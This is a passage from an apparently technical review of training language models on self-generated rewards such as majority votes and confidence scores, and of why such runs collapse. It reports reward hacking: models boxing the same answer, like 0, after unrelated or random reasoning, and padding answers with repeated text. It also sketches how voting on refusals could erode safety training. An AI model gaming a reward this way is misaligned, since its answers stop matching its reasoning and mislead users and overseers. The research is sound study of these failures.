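Some gains may not depend on the reward being informative. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with increasingly poor rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 percentage points with gold rewards, 27.1 with stored majority votes, 24.1 with a reward for matching a wrong majority answer, 21.4 with a coin flip for each response, and 13.8 with a reward for including a boxed answer.

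The wrong-majority reward resembles the 32-problem experiment on a much larger scale. It gained only 2.7 points more than the coin-flip reward, so most of its gain cannot be credited to the labels. Rewarding all majority votes, correct and incorrect, gained 5.7 points more than the coin flip.

The pattern did not carry over well to other models or newer questions. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of all these models, gold rewards clearly worked better than the others, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by $-0.4$ to $+4.5$ points.

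Shao and colleagues partly attribute the gains to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason in Python-style code without running it. Before training, 65% of its responses used such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added only 11.5. More frequent code reasoning is therefore not enough to explain a gain of 21.4 points.

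It is also unclear why a coin-flip reward would strengthen this habit, since it gives every response an average advantage of zero. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. If clipping caps relative increases at 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise by ten percentage points, but a token with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. Clipping could therefore favour habits that are already common.

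Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give good evidence against the clipping explanation. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most rollouts are right. By their own formula, however, random rewards lose, on average, the entire signal that gold rewards would have provided. Their proposal may explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it would rise on average.

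Another explanation is contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised answers in Qwen2.5 models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

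Contamination probably does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not gain as much. But the Llama model's base and teacher were also contaminated, so its gain shows only that the effect is not limited to Qwen models.

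*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the prompt matters too. When an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether a maths instruction accompanied the strings. Neither the strings nor the rewards contained any information about correct answers, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour the model already had.

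Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced some reported gains without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations of the same models did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly evaluated starting model.

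This dispute weakens the evidence from Wilson and colleagues' training gains more than the evidence from their gradient measurements. The gains come from a Qwen model, so part of them might have appeared with an uninformative reward. The gradient measurements are harder to dismiss, because the update from a random reward had a cosine similarity near zero with the update from the gold reward. But they show only that voting and gold rewards change the model in similar ways over a step, and both may mostly reinforce habits the model already has.

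### How the accounts fit together

The one-problem account and the batch account describe different conditions. If training returns to a few problems many times, each problem's own votes can determine its answer, as they did for the 32 wrongly labelled problems. If training draws new problems in large batches, the direction they share matters far more. The two effects can occur together. In the majority-vote run by Wilson and colleagues, the gap between the vote reward and accuracy on training prompts grew from 0.09 to 0.15, a sign that the model was placing more weight on wrong majorities, while accuracy on other problems rose.

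An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by taking problems whose majority answer is wrong and including a random half of them in training. If a problem's own votes determine its answer, the included problems should stay wrong more often than the excluded ones. If the other problems in the batch determine it, both halves should improve equally. Repeating the comparison after each pass through the data would show when a problem's own votes begin to dominate.

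The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using uninformative rewards as controls, so the same experiment would need runs with random and format-only rewards. It should also use models from several families and questions written after the models' training data was collected. If models corrected as many excluded problems in the control runs as they did with majority voting, the improvement would not be evidence that the model had learned from its votes.

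## Failures of agreement rewards

Over a few dozen training steps, rewarding a model for matching the majority vote changes it in similar ways to rewarding it for matching an answer key. In longer runs, the vote reward usually keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall. When accuracy starts to fall depends heavily on the model and the number of training problems.

### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues named their version of the majority-vote reward Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). It uses the same rule as TTRL but trains on a large set of separate problems instead of the test questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 rollouts per prompt and compared it with the same model trained on gold rewards. They tested both on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, a somewhat easier set of American competition problems.

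Early in training, SRT raised accuracy almost as much as the gold reward did. The majority votes also became more accurate, so later steps had better pseudo-labels. Making the model's initial most common answer to each problem more likely could not produce this improvement, because it never changes which answer wins the vote. The result fits the evidence that training on some problems corrects the votes on others.

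On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at nearly the same step on every test set. The vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model then jumped together, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers read the collapsed model's responses and found random strings of tokens that ended in the same answer whatever the question, such as "the solution is 1", and so earned the full vote reward.

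The jump in KL divergence suggests that the model did more than settle on its initial majority answers, as Theorem 1 of He and colleagues predicts. In the limit of that theorem, the policy is the starting model with every losing answer removed. If the winning answer began with probability $p_0$, the divergence on that prompt is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\infty \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{p_0}$$

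A policy that always gives an answer found in 40% of the starting model's rollouts has a divergence of at least $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ from that model. If the starting model answers "1" in only one rollout out of 10,000, a policy that always answers "1" has a divergence of at least $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, and replacing the reasoning with random text adds more. A model therefore has to move much further from its starting point to give the same answer to every prompt than to settle on the answers it already gave most often.

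### Collapse in the most stable setting

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a much smaller general-purpose model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they also trained on DAPO. At first, majority voting matched or exceeded gold training on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, test accuracy and reward accuracy both declined while the vote reward kept rising.

Poorly chosen settings might have caused the decline, so the researchers varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts. They tested the majority vote and four confidence rewards, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. They then combined the most stable settings and extended the run, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

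The mini-batch size and the number of rollouts greatly affected when collapse occurred. Collapse came sooner with 32 rollouts per problem than with eight. A vote among more rollouts is less noisy, so it picks the leading answer more reliably, even when that answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, the correct answer wins about 6% of votes among eight rollouts but only 0.5% of votes among 32.

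Collapse also came sooner with smaller mini-batches, which use fewer problems for each parameter update. With a batch of 32 problems and a mini-batch of one, the optimiser makes 32 updates from one round of voting, and most of them use rollouts from an earlier version of the policy. At this setting, with eight rollouts, seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families fell below 1% reward accuracy after 14 to 195 steps.

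He et al. describe the decline under majority voting as gradual, whereas Shafayat et al. describe a sudden and complete collapse. They are probably describing different stages of training. The comparison that showed the gradual decline covered one pass through the DAPO dataset, or about 270 steps at the default batch size of 64. Shafayat et al.'s model was still improving after that many steps.

### Runs that did not collapse

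He and colleagues conclude from the tuning experiments that collapse is a fundamental limitation of internal rewards, and that settings affect only when it happens. However, some runs in their other experiments had not collapsed by the time they ended.

One set of runs differed only in the number of training problems drawn from DAPO. Each run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per batch, so it visited problems 19,200 times in total. The middle column below shows the average number of visits per problem, which is that total divided by the number of problems.

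| Training problems | Visits per problem | Outcome after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Reward hacking |

The researchers repeated the three smallest settings with different random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

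The runs that repeated problems most were the least prone to collapse, so collapse cannot simply come from voting on the same problem too many times. With 16,384 problems, the model voted on most of them only once or twice and still learned to exploit the reward, so what it learned must have carried over from one problem to another. A default answer shared across problems would carry over much more than a separate preferred answer for each of 32 problems.

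A run on test questions supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and accuracy on both those problems and AIME 2024 rose and then levelled off. When they trained on DAPO with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual. Many of the early successes with internal rewards came from training on small sets of test questions, so they provide little evidence about training on thousands of problems.

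The starting model also matters. On DAPO, the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to nearly zero by step 200, while that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed above 0.8 throughout. DeepSeek trained the second model to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1 model, but it started from the mathematics variant of Qwen2.5, so imitation may not account for the whole difference. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. A version that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) improved at first and collapsed later.

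These results do not show that collapse is inevitable. When a base model was trained on a large, difficult set of problems, better settings delayed collapse but did not prevent it. Runs with few problems, or with a model that had already learned to write out long reasoning, did not collapse before they ended.

### Sound reasoning followed by 0

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested majority voting on more subjects. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and compared the majority-vote reward with a gold reward. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics variant, improved, and it did so in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily in science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output.

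Whether a model appears to succeed can depend on the length of the run. Qwen2.5-3B would have counted as a success in science after the paper's standard 496 updates. The success of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also be temporary, since the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in SRT.

In an example from Rahman and colleagues, the model reasons soundly about unrelated questions but gives 0 as the final answer to each. On the problem about the divisors of 360, such a model would factorise the number, work out $4 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 24$ and then put 0 in the answer box.

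The reward makes such a response easy to learn because the vote counts only the boxed answer, and nothing checks whether that answer matches the derivation. Once 0 is winning votes, a rollout that derives 24 but boxes 0 gets the full reward. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the update strengthens the correct derivation along with the wrong answer.

The KL penalty hardly discourages the model from boxing 0 every time, because only the last few tokens have to change. Suppose the starting model would box 0 after a finished derivation one time in a million. Boxing 0 every time then adds $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ to the divergence of the whole response. With the weight of $\beta = 0.001$ that Rahman and colleagues used, the resulting penalty is about 0.014, while going from half the rollouts agreeing to all of them agreeing raises the average reward by 0.5.

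A fixed answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning before it stays sound or decays into the random text that Shafayat and colleagues found. If the reasoning stays sound, reading it alone would miss the failure. The collapsed state is also hard to leave, because when all rollouts for a prompt agree, every advantage is zero and only the weak KL penalty pulls the model back.

### Why some models tolerate weak rewards

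Majority voting was one of several weak rewards that Rahman and colleagues studied. In another experiment, they replaced some of the correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer among 96 sampled responses to the problem. These wrong labels imitate the errors of a majority vote but stay fixed during training.

Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which are rare in training data. On the mathematics problems, Llama's training reward rose along nearly the same curve regardless of how many labels were wrong, so the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

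Qwen models could learn in science even when 70% of the labels were their own most common wrong answers, but Qwen2.5-3B collapsed there when its votes supplied the labels. This supports the view that votes that change during training are more dangerous than a fixed set of errors. However, the two experiments were not matched. The fixed-label experiment used 2,048 problems, and its remaining labels were guaranteed to be correct.

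To explain the differences between models, Rahman and colleagues measured how quickly the training reward levels off. They define the saturation step as the first step when the average reward reaches 99% of the run's maximum. Trained with gold rewards on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302, after gaining 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated at step 55, after gaining 10.8 points, and its accuracy then slipped. The researchers interpret fast saturation as memorisation.

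The Llama model's responses were more varied than those of the Qwen models, so a lack of variety does not seem to explain its failure. He and colleagues saw something similar under majority voting, where the base models began with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts but collapsed sooner, so starting with varied responses evidently does not protect a model from failure.

According to Rahman and colleagues, the Llama model lacked faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that is consistent with the final answer and sufficient to justify it. They used a separate language model to judge faithfulness. On the mathematics problems, far fewer of Llama's correct answers followed from the reasoning that preceded them. Deriving 24 and then boxing 0 is an extreme case of unfaithful reasoning. However, the researchers measured faithfulness during training on eight problems with gold rewards,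 so their results do not show how it changes as a vote collapses.

They then tried to fix the weakness before reinforcement learning began. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B, they fine-tuned one version on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning and another on the same problems with only the final solutions. They also made versions of both that were first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Under the majority-vote reward, the versions fine-tuned on full reasoning improved, and the one also trained on the mathematical text improved most. The versions fine-tuned only on solutions did not improve, and neither did Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

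This is good evidence that preparation before reinforcement learning can change whether voting works, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, because fine-tuning on full reasoning also taught the model to write much longer solutions and gave it nearly four times as many tokens to learn from. The result is consistent with the slower collapse of fine-tuned models in He and colleagues' runs, but neither experiment shows that such a model can train on its own votes indefinitely.

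### Correct answers that lose the vote

Majority voting rewards a wrong answer whenever that answer is more common than the correct one. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that this happens often on complex reasoning tasks. In the weak-supervision experiments, for example, Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, and sampled them as evenly as possible across those 15 success rates. Correct responses were therefore in the minority on about seven in 15 problems, though some would still win the vote because wrong answers can be split.

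The researchers needed an answer key to make this selection. The selection removed every problem that the model never solved, where voting can only reward a wrong answer. In that respect, their training sets were more favorable to voting than an unfiltered set would be.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes how self-generated rewards over-reward wrong answers more than they under-reward correct ones. For majority voting, this follows from counting the rewards. If the winning answer is correct, every reward matches the gold reward. If it is wrong, each rollout that gave it receives a 1 instead of a 0, and each correct rollout receives a 0 instead of a 1. The winning answer has at least as many rollouts as the correct one, so the average vote reward is never lower than the accuracy of the rollouts. When the winning answer is wrong, the gap between the average reward and accuracy is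 the winning answer's share of the rollouts minus the correct answer's share.

The same counting helps to explain why agreement grows faster under voting than under gold training. In the divisor example, the wrong answer 6 started with 40% of the rollouts and the correct answer 24 with 35%. Suppose each small update multiplies the weight of the rewarded answer by 1.1 and then rescales all the probabilities. If the group is large enough for 6 to win every vote, the shares develop as follows:

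| Updates | Leading answer's share, vote | Leading answer's share, gold | Accuracy, vote | Accuracy, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 42% | 39% | 34% | 37% |
| 5 | 52% | 46% | 28% | 46% |
| 10 | 63% | 58% | 21% | 58% |

When the most common answer is wrong but some rollouts are correct, gold rewards lower agreement at first because the correct answer has to overtake the wrong one, whereas majority-vote rewards raise agreement from the first update. When no rollout is correct, gold rewards leave agreement unchanged, but majority-vote rewards still raise it. The two rewards raise agreement at the same rate only when the majority answer is correct. On any mixture of these problems, the model's answers should therefore become unanimous sooner with majority-vote rewards. Experiments by He and colleagues fit this prediction: entropy fell faster with majority-vote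 rewards than with gold rewards.

An early lead for a wrong answer is also hard to reverse, because a correct answer that has become rare almost always loses the vote. The wrong answer is then very likely to persist unless updates from other problems correct it.

Such lock-in is one explanation for the collapse of whole runs. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, which also reports a collapse in performance under majority voting, attributes it to a model whose preferred answers differ from the true ones. This explains falling accuracy on problems with wrong majorities, but not why a model would give the same answer to every question, including those it used to answer correctly. The spread of a shared answer is a separate failure and does far more damage. In the run on 32 problems with wrong majorities, nearly every error was locked in, yet accuracy on other problems rose.

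### Voting on behaviour other than answers

Majority voting can also be applied to answers that aren't numbers. Suppose a program sorted a model's responses to a harmful request into refusals and compliant replies, and rewarded the larger group. With $\beta = 1$, a model that refused 70% of the time would refuse 86% of the time after one full update and 95% after two. A model that complied 70% of the time would become more compliant at the same rate.

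A vote of this kind would strengthen the first model's safety training and erode the second's, even with the same reward. The effect would depend on how the model already behaved and which requests it received during training. This matters for systems that learn from user prompts, because users then choose the prompts used for the vote. The updates could also affect accuracy on ordinary problems, since the same parameters produce the model's reasoning.

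## Failures of confidence rewards

Unlike a majority vote, confidence rewards score every token the model writes, so their failures are visible in the text of the responses. Responses may become extremely short, repeat phrases, or stop including the model's checks of its own work. The reward formula partly predicts which failure occurs, but the model and the task also matter.

### Short responses and repeated text

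RLSC uses the simplest confidence reward, the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Each extra token usually lowers the reward because its probability is usually below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and a response of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003. Length can therefore outweigh confidence. A careful solution of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.99, scores 0.05, while a 20-token guess with probability 0.9 per token scores 0.12.

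GRPO magnifies such differences because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight rollouts is far more probable than the rest, it gets an advantage of about $+2.65$ and the others get about $-0.38$. Rounding aside, these advantages are the same even when all eight probabilities are tiny.

Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes the penalty on length but rewards padding. Suppose a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.9 per token, so its average log-probability is $-0.105$. If the model then adds 300 tokens of repeated text, each with probability 0.999, the average rises to $-0.027$, although the solution is no better. If the reward were the product of the token probabilities, the same padding would cut it by about a quarter. Token-level entropy is also an average and favours padding for the same reason, since a phrase is easy to predict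 once it has appeared several times.

He et al. saw both failures when they compared five internal rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained the model on DAPO and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | How it uses the tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product | Responses became very brief |
| Sequence log-probability | Average | Responses filled up with repetition |
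| Token-level entropy | Average | Responses filled up with repetition |
| Self-certainty | Average | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |
| Majority vote | Compares final answers only | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |

They suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce the bias towards brevity, but the two entropy-based rewards in the table already do this and failed through repetition instead.

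The formula does not clearly explain why self-certainty did better. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so predictable padding can raise it. It has no upper limit, because it grows as the probabilities of unlikely tokens shrink, whereas negative entropy cannot exceed zero. He et al. attribute the slower decline to the comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider less aggressive than maximising probability directly. They did not test this explanation separately.

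Another possibility is that the model learned less from self-certainty. In the tuning experiments, training with it was stable across different mini-batch sizes and numbers of rollouts, including settings that made the other confidence rewards collapse early, but accuracy improved little. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common during training, delayed collapse with the other three confidence rewards, but with self-certainty it kept entropy high and lowered accuracy.

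### Eighty steps of mathematics

Zhang and colleagues tracked three of these rewards more closely in *No Free Lunch*. They trained on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 128 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and a weak KL penalty. The runs lasted 80 steps, or about 1.4 passes through the data. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500 for two of the rewards.

| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
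|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token-level entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token-level entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token-level entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
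| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Token-level entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 | 52.4 | collapsed | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Token-level entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

The researchers conclude that accuracy generally rises until about step 20 and then falls. The self-certainty run on Qwen2.5-3B shows this pattern most clearly, ending seven points below its starting accuracy. With sequence log-probability, the same model had already collapsed by step 20. In these collapses, gradients became extremely large and responses suddenly became much shorter. Both rewards that collapsed are averages, so rewarding an average does not always lead to long, repetitive text.

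Token-level entropy fits the pattern less well. On Qwen3-4B, it raised MATH500 accuracy by about 20 points, and most of the gain remained at step 80. But the same model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 50.0% to 61.5% at step 20, then fell to 30.8% at step 80. The reported AIME scores are all multiples of 1/26, so the drop was probably from 16 correct answers to 8.

Response length limits may explain why the two benchmarks moved in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME. A model that learns to reason more briefly will hit the limit less often on MATH500, but on AIME it may omit reasoning that it needed and had room for.

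Of the three rewards, self-certainty lasted longest on Qwen2.5-3B but had the lowest final MATH500 accuracy on both Qwen3 models. The slow decline He and colleagues observed is therefore not a general property of the reward.

### From better formatting to worse reasoning

To find out where the early gains came from, Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses on MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format:

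| Response | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |

At step 20, 28 more responses had a correct answer in the correct format, but the number of correct answers in any format fell from 291 to 289. Better formatting therefore accounts for the whole gain in this run. By step 40, the number of correct answers had fallen to 261. The paper reports 235, which is the number of wrong answers, so the two totals appear to be swapped.

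The researchers attribute both the gain and the decline to a loss of "transitional words". They counted occurrences of 14 words, including "but", "wait", "maybe", "check" and "alternatively", that often mark a change of direction in reasoning. A model tends to be uncertain when it writes such a word, so a reward for low entropy discourages these words. This account of the harm is more concrete than the paper's proofs that the rewards reduce entropy.

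Losing some of these words can help. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B correctly calculated a product of sines as 9/256 after about 2,900 tokens, but then started checking the result by another method and reached the length limit without boxing an answer. After 40 training steps with the token-level entropy reward, it gave a short solution to the same problem and boxed the correct answer.

After 80 training steps, the model finished too quickly. Asked for the remainder of a polynomial divided by $x^2 - 1$, it chose a valid method but added $5x + 7x - 12x - 8x - 5x$ to get $-5x$ instead of $-13x$, then boxed $-5x + 3$ without checking. Substituting $x = 1$ would have exposed the mistake, because the polynomial equals $-10$ there and the model's remainder equals $-2$. Zhang and colleagues describe this change as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence.

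The word counts partly support this account. With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of transitional words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B over 80 steps and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B. But in Qwen3-4B it was 0.044 at both step 20 and step 80, while MATH500 accuracy fell by about five points. Using fewer transitional words may cause worse reasoning or may just be a sign of it. An experiment that kept these words while lowering entropy elsewhere would help show which.

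### Instruction-tuned models and starting entropy

The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K with all three rewards. Its GSM8K score fell from 86.0% to 74.5% over 80 steps with self-certainty as the reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that instruction-tuned models gain little because their entropy is already low.

They tested this by merging the base and instruct versions of a model. Each merged model's parameters are a weighted average, where $r$ is the weight of the instruct version:

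$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

When trained with self-certainty, the merged models with $r$ from 0 to 0.15 improved substantially. Their starting entropies ranged from 0.828 down to 0.489. The model with $r = 0.2$ and the pure instruct model, which had starting entropies of 0.436 and 0.377, improved little or not at all.

The association is clear, but merging changes more than entropy. Adding the instruct version's parameters presumably also improves the model's formatting, which leaves fewer formatting errors for training to fix. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of entropy.

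The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models is also less clear here. Zhang and colleagues treat Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, whereas He and colleagues call the instruction-tuned version Qwen3-1.7B and the base version Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If Zhang and colleagues used the models that usually go by these names, two instruction-tuned models gained more than ten points on MATH500 with token-level entropy.

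He et al. object that starting entropy does not predict which models fail, because the base models in their runs started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner. They conclude that a change in entropy results from sharpening and does not determine whether sharpening helps.

This objection only partly settles the question, because those runs used a majority-vote reward. High starting entropy might also allow larger early gains and still lead to an earlier collapse. But in the Llama pair, the fine-tuned model was the one that improved before collapsing, so higher entropy did not bring a larger early gain there.

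Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is the main exception to the decline in *No Free Lunch*. Its accuracy kept rising with self-certainty as the reward, but with token-level entropy it fell slightly on MATH500 between steps 60 and 80. Zhang and colleagues suggest extensive mathematical training allows the model to reason well with fewer transitional words, but they did not test this. Formatting probably explains much of the model's rise on GSM8K from 26.5% to 77.9%. The exception is also weak evidence for confidence rewards because the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH500 even when the reward was decided by coin flip.

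### Limits that the method's proponents report

Agarwal et al., whose results are among the strongest for minimising entropy, describe it as drawing out abilities that pretraining had already produced, and do not claim that it teaches a model new reasoning abilities. Their reinforcement learning runs relied on confident answers tending to be correct, and they used validation results to decide when to stop. He et al. list the Agarwal paper among those that draw attention to reward hacking and collapse.

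Agarwal and colleagues also test EM-INF, which lowers entropy by adjusting the model's token scores while it generates a response, without changing its parameters. They report that this enabled a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to match or exceed GPT-4o on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. EM-INF can still make a wrong response more likely, but the error cannot build up over training because the parameters are never updated.

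### Confidence rewards for code

Programming is a natural use for confidence rewards because correct programs can look entirely different, which makes voting hard to apply. Running the programs on the same inputs would give some evidence of whether they agree, but would require much of the work that internal rewards are supposed to avoid.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore left out voting and compared four confidence rewards: self-certainty, token-level entropy, average sequence log-probability, and probability disparity, which is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They trained their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 6,753 competitive programming problems with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. For comparison, they used GRPO with rewards from test cases.

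On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, which has 279 problems, training with test cases reached 15.4% accuracy after 100 steps. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% after only 30 steps with token-level entropy as the reward, and at 15.1% after 50 steps with sequence log-probability. It declined the most with self-certainty, falling to 9.3% by step 200. He and colleagues had found the same model stable when trained on mathematics with a majority-vote reward, so a model that already writes long reasoning can still decline under some internal rewards.

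Jin and colleagues identify four failures that occurred together: shorter responses, lower entropy, less reasoning and more repetition.

| Measure | Early in training | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Test cases, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy measured from sampled tokens | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
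| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

All four rewards are averages, so none directly penalises length. Shortening the reasoning can still increase the reward when the reasoning is less predictable than the program that follows it. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5 and a 200-token program with an average entropy of 0.1, giving an overall average of 0.43. Removing the reasoning lowers the average to 0.10. Keeping the reasoning and adding 2,000 repeated tokens with entropy 0.01 lowers the average to 0.17. Both changes increase the reward without improving the program.

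When Jin and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, three of the four rewards ended with responses near the 8,192-token limit after 150 to 170 steps with 16 rollouts. With eight or 12 rollouts, responses under the same three rewards shrank to roughly 950 to 1,400 tokens. The main comparison also used 16 rollouts but had short responses at step 100, so either the responses lengthened after that or separate runs failed in opposite directions. A monitor that checked only for short responses would miss some of these failures.

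Confidence also became less useful for identifying correct programs. Jin and colleagues sampled eight responses to each LiveCodeBench problem after 105 training steps. The model trained with test cases tended to assign higher confidence to correct programs than to incorrect ones. Training with self-certainty as the reward raised confidence in both and narrowed the difference.

Later training with test cases could repair some of the damage. After 40 steps of this training, the self-certainty checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. The token-entropy checkpoint from step 105 recovered better, reaching 14.8%. Starting with a confidence reward gave no clear gain in accuracy over using test cases throughout, though it could reduce the number of test cases needed early on.

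Training directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Responses became much shorter around step 70, and single-sample accuracy fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward. He et al. had seen stable training on 40 mathematics test problems, but that set was smaller and the reward was based on a majority vote.

Random rewards sometimes matched or beat confidence rewards. When Jin and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 16,000-token limit, random rewards reached 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% for the best confidence reward and 18.5% for test-case rewards. Random rewards also beat all four confidence rewards on AIME 2024. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, they judged random and confidence rewards comparable, and test-case rewards again did best.

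With Qwen3-4B, however, self-certainty reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench version 5, well ahead of test cases at 34.6%, and kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. On version 6, which contains newer problems, self-certainty and test cases were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can benefit from confidence rewards without severe collapse. Size alone cannot explain this, since the 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit in the same way. Their experiments also did not include a random-reward run for Qwen3-4B, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from confidence itself.

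## Failures when models write or grade their own problems

In all the experiments described so far, people wrote the questions, even when the model supplied the reward. Some systems have the model write the questions too, and others have it grade responses explicitly instead of inferring quality from votes or confidence. Both changes can cause new failures. A model that writes questions can fill its training set with ones that have no definite answer, and a model that grades responses can give high marks to ones that contain no solution.

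### The self-play loop

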